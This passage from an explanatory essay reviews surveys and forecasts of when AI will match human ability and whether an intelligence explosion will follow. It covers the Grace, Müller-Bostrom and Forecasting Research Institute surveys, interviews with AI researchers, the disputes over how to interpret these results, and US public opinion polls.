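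The court might also find that AI agents attacked other people's computers but order only better security. To stop five companies from developing any new models, the groups would have to persuade a judge that nothing less would protect the public. That would be hard without evidence that a loss of control was likely enough to outweigh the benefits of continued development, so this case could bring a court much closer to judging the prediction.

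## When do experts expect AI to match people?

Judges and officials cannot measure how soon AI might match people, so they depend on forecasts. The most quoted forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. News reports usually reduce each survey to one year, such as 2040 or 2047, but the researchers' answers range from the near future to never, and a small change in the wording of the question can move that year by decades.

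### How a timeline survey works

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, usually a year with a probability. Survey organisers collect timelines in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they name three probabilities, such as 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and respondents give a year for each. In the fixed-years format, they name three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now, and respondents give a probability for each. The organisers then fit a curve to each person's answers, which gives a probability for every year, and combine the curves into one.

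Suppose that three invented researchers, answering in 2026, gave these years for human-level AI:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2036 | 2046 |
| Ben | 2036 | 2056 | 2086 |
| Carla | 2076 | 2176 | 2326 |

The simplest curve joins each person's answers with straight lines, starting at zero in 2026 and continuing at the slope of the last segment until it reaches 100 per cent. In 2046 Ana's line is at 90 per cent, Ben's at 30 and Carla's at 4, so the average is 41 per cent. Ten years later the lines are at 100, 50 and 6, and the average is 52. The average passes 50 per cent in 2053, which would be the headline date.

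Other ways of combining the same answers give different dates. The middle curve of the three is always Ben's, which reaches 50 per cent in 2056. Averaging the three 50 per cent years gives 2089, because Carla's is so late. The choice of method matters more at higher probabilities. The average probability doesn't reach 80 per cent until 2151, but Ben's curve reaches it in about 2079.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve whose shape depends on two numbers, to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities. Such a curve generally cannot match all three of a person's answers exactly. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that one respondent gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. The combined result hardly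 changed when he used curves that matched every answer. It changed a good deal when he took the middle curve instead of the average, and he has very little confidence that either method is better.

### Early polls

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) published the votes alongside their own survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

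Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "AGI" because these would have linked the questionnaire to one camp. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
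|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall medians were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. The mean year for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, much later than the median, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the average up.

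The 2040 figure, which the White House's science council quoted in 2016, depends heavily on the answers of people who had attended the AGI conferences. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, points out that they were the largest group, had the highest response rate and might be expected to favour early dates. The criticism is fair, though the other groups' medians were only eight to ten years later.

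Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance of a machine that could match a typical worker in most professions. Only seven of the 170 respondents (4 per cent) answered "never". At Dartmouth 41 per cent did, but that question was about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which is harder. Some people may also have answered carelessly. About 30 of Müller and Bostrom's respondents agreed that no research method would ever contribute to building such a machine, yet most of them apparently went on to name a year for it.

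### Grace's four surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has run the largest series of surveys. Her respondents have recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 and 2022 waves drew on two conferences, and later waves drew on five conferences and a journal.

Grace and her colleagues ask about human-level machine intelligence, which they call "high-level" and define as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human matters in itself, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that new technology spreads slowly is no reason to give a later date.

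This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, and including the last few tasks can add decades to a forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median forecast was 25 years for an even chance that AI could automate 90 per cent of the tasks people are paid to do, and 50 years for 99 per cent.

Grace's group also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Each date below is the year in which the combined probability reaches 50 per cent.

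| Wave | Replies | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first wave of the survey, for which Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that they contacted about 4,271 for the second. AI Impacts also reports that in 2023 they had 18,459 working email addresses and offered participants $50.

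Researchers answered the latest wave of the survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents had therefore not seen any of the progress of 2025 and 2026. The organisers analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people they had invited by mistake.

The date for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The wider sample does not explain the jump, because authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as everyone else. By the end of 2024 the date had moved another five years earlier.

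Sceptics have long observed that human-level AI always seems to be about 20 years away. The expected wait has recently fallen from 45 years to 18, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this continues that habit or reflects what researchers have learned from AI's progress. The predicted date has moved earlier, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if researchers were simply repeating "20 years". That is evidence that they have changed their minds, although the old habit would also produce a wait of about 18 years. The next survey wave or two should help to show which explanation is right.

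The headline date also leaves out the probability that researchers put on earlier years. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2027.

### Every task or every occupation?

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every wave of the survey it has been more than fifty years later. Grace and colleagues assigned the two questions at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering them.

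The definition covers every task, including running a shop for a year. It therefore includes what a list of smaller tasks might leave out, such as a surgeon's or shop manager's duty to combine many tasks and take responsibility for the result.

The questions had different lead-ups. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to give a later date. Respondents who received the task question didn't do this exercise, but Grace and colleagues told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers don't know how much either difference matters.

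The effect was large in the individual answers from 2023. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task within 40 years, but only a 10 per cent chance that they could do every occupation within 50. Adamczewski also found that opinion about occupations was polarised. For 2080 and 2100, many people gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100 per cent, so an average of 50 per cent can be an answer that hardly any of them gave.

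The format of the question also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked to name years gave an even chance of machines doing every task within 17 years. For those who were given years and asked for probabilities, the figure was 34 years. The second format has produced later forecasts in every wave for which Grace and colleagues have reported the comparison.

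These differences suggest that many researchers have no settled date and work one out when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Their answers about specific tasks also suggest this. Between 2016 and 2023, the predicted date for AI to do all tasks moved closer, but the dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in both surveys moved further away.

The 2023 survey produced an early date for tasks and a late date for occupations, so writers can cite whichever suits their argument. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the early date and one gave both. He prefers to combine the answers to both questions, and his method gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will match people by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Respondents still differed widely, with the middle half putting the chance by 2048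 anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent.

A merged figure makes selective quotation harder, but the two answers it averages are still inconsistent. Another question from Grace and colleagues gives slight support to the earlier date. They asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast in 2023 for every task and far short of the 93 years forecast for every occupation. However, this estimate relies on the researchers' guesses about how much of the distance remained.

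### The newest forecasts

The most recent large survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Since 2025 it has regularly questioned its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

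The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, and their median year was 2047.

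Multiplying the two medians to account for the condition gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Even odds would come in about 2057, not 2050. This calculation is only a rough guide to any one expert's view.

The panel's date is later than the 2042 of Grace's latest wave, even though the panel answered more than a year afterwards. This is puzzling because the institute's AGI need not do physical work, beat the very best professionals or be cheaper than people, so it should come before Grace's machines, which must do every task better and more cheaply. The panel's AGI must also be on sale and recognised by most of the panel, while Grace's respondents consider only what is feasible, but those conditions seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two surveys also questioned different kinds of experts and used different methods.

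The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimates of how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This suggests a modest but real shift, since the same people answered both times and the change cannot come from a difference in who replied.

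The panel has also had trouble with wording. In an early wave, panellists estimated what share of the panel would later describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported those shares as probabilities. The two can be very different. Someone who thinks moderate progress is 60 per cent likely and rapid progress 40 per cent likely may reasonably expect nearly everyone to choose "moderate". The institute revised its report after readers objected in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The AGI question avoids this mistake because panellists directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

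Forecasters who volunteer tend to give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey about progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, and 90 per cent of them expected such AI by 2040.

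On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the platform's forecast was a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. TechBullion gives the wrong date for Grace's 2023 survey, so its other figures need some caution.

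Some forecasts give a date but no definition. On 8 October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report*, whose last prediction for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to judge whether it was right.

### Who answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take Grace's 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics also declined, the published dates would be too early.

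Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", and that about 15 per cent of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. In 2024 she asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so. Only a dozen answered, and two mentioned worries about the consequences of such research. From this tiny sample, she thinks opinions could account for something like 10 per cent of the refusals, though she considers that unlikely.

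In 2023, 85 per cent of the people contacted did not reply. If a tenth of them, or 8.5 per cent of everyone contacted, thought human-level AI had no chance of arriving by 2047, and the rest held the same views as those who replied, the combined probability for 2047 would fall only from 50 to about 46 per cent. But the assumption about the rest is hard to check, and with a 10 per cent response rate in the latest wave, the estimate depends heavily on it.

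Other gaps in the sample probably make the dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than others do, and they were less likely to respond in 2023. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which Grace draws her sample.

Company staff may know about unreleased models, while academics have less to gain from optimism, so neither group is clearly the better judge. Company leaders give earlier dates. TechBullion reports that in 2026 Amodei thought AGI possible by 2027 and Hassabis gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2030. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected much slower progress than these leaders do. Yet the study found no systematic differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry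 professionals and policy experts, so a person's profession may matter less than whether they have chosen to work on building AGI.

Similarly, when Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, those attending the one devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Grace and colleagues concede that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists have often predicted poorly even in their own subjects. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

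If a question's wording pushes everyone in the same direction, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the biased answer. A large group can be accurate even when its members are not, but only if their errors cancel out because some people guess too early and others too late for unrelated reasons. A gap of 69 years between two randomly chosen groups shows that wording can shift everyone's answers the same way.

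A better reply is that people who are good at forecasting give similar dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters expected AGI only three years earlier than its experts did. Superforecasters also haven't clearly been better than experts at predicting AI in the short run. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI and other risks that had been settled by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts had. But nobody has a record of forecasting AI decades ahead, and success over two or three years may not carry over to longer forecasts.

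AI Impacts offers a more modest defence. A government that regulates AI, or decides not to, is already relying on a guess about the future, and the guesses of informed people are usually better than unstated ones. Surveys are also good evidence of what researchers believe, even if they are poor evidence of when AI will match people. If a politician claims that experts regard human-level AI as fantasy, the surveys contradict that claim.

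80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of expert forecast. It finds that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but that none was especially reliable. It concludes that the forecasts together neither show that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out. That seems right, so quoting a survey isn't enough to dismiss or announce AGI's early arrival.

### What a date leaves open

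Even a researcher who answers 2098 accepts that AI will match people, and only someone who answers "never" denies it. The 20 per cent chance that the institute's panel will not recognise AGI before 2100 is harder to interpret. It could reflect doubt that such a machine is possible, or the prospect of a war, a ban or slower progress.

An early date does not imply an intelligence explosion, since AI could match people in 2030 and then improve slowly. An explosion could also come before AI matches people at everything, because it requires AI that is good at AI research but not necessarily at surgery or plumbing. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore tracks the arrival of an "automated coder" that could take over programming at an AI company. According to the title of the group's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*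 (2026), the explosion will probably come in 2027. Survey organisers have to ask other researchers separately whether they expect an explosion at all, as Grace and colleagues did.

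## Do experts expect an intelligence explosion, and why do they disagree?

AI researchers disagree widely about the argument for an intelligence explosion, and more of them doubt it than accept it. Their answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. AI progress in those years led them to move their date for human-level machine intelligence 14 years earlier, but it apparently did little to change their views about an intelligence explosion.

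### How soon would superintelligence follow?

Experts disagreed about this long before capable AI systems existed. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

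In their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked a question closer to Good's argument. They told respondents to assume that machines could already carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person, then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years.

| Group | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
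|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

The two-year figures measure belief in an explosion better than the thirty-year figures. If machines took thirty years to get from typical human ability to far beyond the best humans, human engineers might have done most of the work at an ordinary pace. But the two-year question covers only a very fast explosion, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask about any period between two and thirty years. The mean two-year answer was 19 per cent, nearly twice the median, because some respondents thought a sudden jump much more likely than the rest did.

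### Is the argument "broadly correct"?

Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct", giving them five ranges of probability to choose from. The argument says that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI would "accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". In less than five years, this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster", or more than ten times as fast. The 2016 answers come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2022 answers from AI Impacts, and the 2023 answers from a later AI Impacts page.

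| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Number of replies | 232 | 386 | 299 |

Believers can argue that most researchers take the argument seriously, since 53 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave it at least about an even chance, while sceptics can point out that 47 per cent thought it unlikely and only 29 per cent thought it likely. The average probability, calculated from the middle of each range, was about 43 per cent in 2016, 45 in 2022 and 44 in 2023. The surveys show no real change, because with some 300 replies, chance alone could move a percentage in the table by up to six points.

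Someone who chose "quite likely" did not necessarily expect an explosion, because the argument applies only if AI does nearly all research. Many researchers thought that was far off. In 2016 the median forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs were the largest category, with 91 answers. Questions about occupations produce late dates, but respondents still expected their own work to be automated well after surgery.

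The wording may also have lowered the figures, because it refers to technological progress in general, whereas an intelligence explosion requires only that AI itself improve faster and faster. A researcher who expected AI to redesign itself within months, but thought new aircraft and power stations would still take years, should have called the argument unlikely.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence existed. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians in 2023 were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. Respondents may have thought a dramatic speed-up more likely because they pictured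 it coming from huge numbers of machines with roughly human ability. The gap is still odd, because the question's definition of "vastly better" included machines that were only vastly cheaper.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* summed up survey answers in 2017 by calling explosive progress "possible but improbable". In 2024, with almost the same numbers, Grace and colleagues wrote that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it "substantial credence".

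In 2022 AI Impacts also asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much research effort. The median answer was 25 per cent less. If the price of computing had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, the median respondent thought progress would have been 60 per cent less. People who believe this have one reason to doubt that extra researchers, human or artificial, could transform the field by themselves.

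Their answer does not rule out an explosion. If halving the effort cuts progress by a quarter, then on the same pattern each doubling raises it by a third, and a tenfold speed-up takes about eight doublings, or some 260 times the effort. No company could hire that many people, and a leading one employs only thousands of researchers. But the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate would be more than enough if the pattern held and the researchers had the computing power for their experiments. The pattern is uncertain, because in 2023 Grace and colleagues found suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent to these questions and thought that some people might have misunderstood them.

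### What 25 researchers said in private

Tick-box survey answers do not show the reasoning behind them, so Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews were anonymous, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of those who agreed by searching the literature for papers on the subject, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. The interviewers had asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with their views. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the other five worked for other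 companies or non-profits.

Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which would do the same "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer required people. One version of their definition adds that AI capabilities would grow exponentially, and another adds that they would grow explosively, beyond human comprehension. These claims differ because capabilities could grow exponentially and still be understood by people.

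Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other danger from AI worse. In 17 interviews, people feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Both could happen if research became only several times faster, so naming this risk does not amount to predicting an intelligence explosion.

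Sixteen of the 25 people interviewed raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and 20 called automated research, which might cause such growth, a leading risk. At least 11 of the 16 doubters must therefore have held both views. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release AI that could greatly speed up AI research. They state in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. The detailed results are more evenly split. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep the systems to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. Those who expected companies to keep the systems mostly thought that a company would not want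 to help its competitors, or would get more value from its limited computing power by using it for research. Those who expected release pointed to companies' constant need for revenue and new investment.

The sharpest division was between company staff and academics. Most staff at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics were more likely to see large obstacles and to doubt explosive growth. One PhD student argued that AI would struggle to find ideas that change a field, because even experts can't reliably recognise such ideas before someone has tested them.

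But neither group was unanimous. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, which he described as a huge search through possible designs and settings. A researcher at a leading company expected a much more gradual change, already under way, rather than a loop that somebody switches on one day. Fifteen interviewees, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be.

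Interviews like these are good at uncovering reasons, including ones a survey designer would not have thought to list, but poor at measuring how common an opinion is. Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 saw a severe risk. Even if the sample had been random, the share of all researchers who hold that view could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 93 per cent. The sample was not random, since most of the interviewees had published on self-improving AI or knew someone who thought about it, and 86 per cent of the people invited did not take part. The comparison between companies and universities is weaker still, because one group had seven people and the other had nine.

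The classification adds uncertainty. Field developed the categories alone, and no second researcher checked them. For the charts that compare the groups, he and his colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each interviewee's position from the transcript, although Anthropic is one of the companies whose staff they set out to study.

Their remarks about national differences need the most caution. A professor from China told them that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just want to make money from AI. One professor's impression is weak evidence about a country with so many researchers. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than others did. The two claims can both be true, because the professor was talking about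 an intelligence explosion, not about when machines will reach human-level intelligence.

### Who has to prove what, and to whom?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that technical knowledge cannot settle the dispute. They study the broader question of whether AGI will transform society, and contrast "transformationalists" with "skeptics". In their view, everyone in the debate relies on scientifically unprovable answers to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate.

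Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions, while a sceptic needs only one unfavourable answer. The burden is heaviest for those who call the transformation certain, and Fisher and Severini think that position rests on something closer to faith in technology than to science.

This is a strong criticism of Kurzweil, who extends his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang. It is weaker against Good, whose argument doesn't require machines with real understanding, a pattern in human history, or faster innovation everywhere. In Fisher and Severini's accelerating world, new ideas overcome bottlenecks across technology as a whole, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin in AI research while medicine and construction stagnated.

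The burden of proof also depends on what the sceptic claims, since anyone who says an explosion will not happen is making a forecast too. Fisher and Severini recognise this and criticise sceptics who fit S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off, to almost everything. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, used such a curve to estimate that internet use would level off at around 72 per cent. It is now about 92 per cent in the United States. Modis had called the figure a rough notion, not a scientific prediction, but the error shows that forecasts that assume a limit can be wrong too.

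Other sceptics refuse to forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years. That position is compatible with an explosion in the 2040s, but surveys that force everyone to give a probability can hide the difference between declining to forecast an explosion and thinking one unlikely.

Fisher and Severini also question who should count as an expert. They point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised. Bostrom then used such surveys in *Superintelligence* to support his expectations. Fisher and Severini think this made old beliefs about the singularity seem scientifically credible.

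The group results partly support them. Leaving out the enthusiasts lowers the estimate, but not enough to make superintelligence a fringe idea. People from the AGI conferences put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at 90 per cent, while the most-cited authors put it at 50 per cent. People from the conference on philosophy and theory, many of whom Müller and Bostrom describe as critical of grand claims about AI, put it at 60 per cent. That was also the median in Grace's much broader surveys of 2022 and 2023, though for a somewhat different question.

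Fisher and Severini want many more philosophers and political theorists to join the debate. The case for including them is good, because an explosion depends partly on how research responds to more labour, and a talented programmer may have no special insight into that. Economists have already contributed a lot by trying to measure this response. But outsiders also need technical knowledge. To judge whether limited computing power will hold the loop back, for example, they need to know whether a small experiment can replace a large one. Fisher and Severini concede that academics in the disciplines they recommend have mostly dismissed the subject, so there are few such experts to invite.

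### Information, assumptions or interests?

Many AI researchers would attribute the disagreement to ignorance. In Grace's 2023 survey, 55 per cent attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. If they are right, concern should fade as people learn and think more. But the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 9 per cent among researchers who had thought a lot about the question, and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. This does not prove that reflection causes concern, since worried people have more reason to reflect.

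Experts disagree partly because company researchers work with models that outsiders have not seen. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories remembered the objections from two and four years earlier, which had "just turned out to be false". If companies keep their best research systems to themselves, as many interviewees expected, the knowledge gap between companies and universities will widen.

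But unequal access to information cannot explain most of the older disagreement. Michie's respondents were divided in 1972, when nobody had privileged access to a powerful model. ChatGPT later gave all AI researchers striking new evidence, yet their answers about an intelligence explosion barely changed. Shared measurements don't guarantee agreement either. METR (2025) reported that researchers were making some progress in measuring AI's ability to do AI research but still disagreed significantly about what the results implied. To find the source of the disagreement, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect in several hypothetical cases.

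Different background assumptions seem to explain this record better. Field's academics had in mind decades of broken promises about AI, while company staff gave more weight to the past few years, when progress had repeatedly beaten expectations. Both are reasonable precedents, and the choice between them largely determines how likely an intelligence explosion looks. Someone who makes that choice early can interpret much of the later evidence to fit it.

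Part of the spread in the surveys may come from people who had never seriously considered the question. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers' answers probably depend less on how they are asked.

Both sides have interests at stake. Some of Field's interviewees noted that AI companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Others said academics risk their reputation or funding if they take an explosion seriously, and one said that people who raise it could be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These pressures must affect what people say in public. They explain less well what people told Field and colleagues anonymously, because company staff had nothing to gain by exaggerating there, and many of them described their industry's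 central ambition as a severe risk.

The larger survey also casts doubt on a simple explanation based on employers. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction. The question was not about an intelligence explosion, and "industry" includes many companies that do not build leading models. Even so, the result suggests that the divide Field found is specific to a few companies, not a general effect of working in industry.

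People may also choose their employer because of what they already believe. Field's interviewees said committed believers tend to leave universities for the leading laboratories. If so, company staff would be more confident than academics even if neither their salaries nor their access to secret models had influenced them. The four former company researchers might have helped to separate these causes, since they had seen inside the laboratories but no longer worked there. But their views on the path to automated research were mixed, and four people are too few to support a conclusion.

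A better test would be to interview the same people again. In 22 of the 25 interviews, Field and colleagues discussed what developments people expected or what evidence would change their minds. Some answers were specific. One professor named an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A researcher at a large technology company would consider an explosion closer if models could judge the quality of research ideas in a field they had not trained on. Another, at a leading AI company, was watching for AI that could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. He thought this might take five more doublings at about four months each, which would put it in the spring of 2027. If someone's milestone passes and their view does not change, they were probably not waiting for more information.

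## What does the public believe?

Most Americans expect machines to become more intelligent than people, and most want AI development to slow down. Polls show much less about whether they expect an intelligence explosion, because pollsters have rarely asked. News reports also mix up four separate beliefs: that superintelligence will come, that it will come soon, that it is dangerous, and that it matters more than jobs, privacy or prices.

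### Do people expect superintelligence?

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) at the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked both groups the same questions. They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences, between August and October.

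Asked how likely AI was to "think on its own" within 20 years, 40 per cent of the public answered extremely or very likely, 24 per cent somewhat likely, and 22 per cent not too or not at all likely. The experts were more sceptical, with 48 per cent thinking it unlikely. But "think on its own" is vague, and a machine could think for itself without being cleverer than any human.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) used a clearer definition. It described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The polling company questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 67 per cent thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, 23 per cent thought that technical limits or governments would prevent it,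 and 11 per cent were unsure. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to expect superhuman AI.

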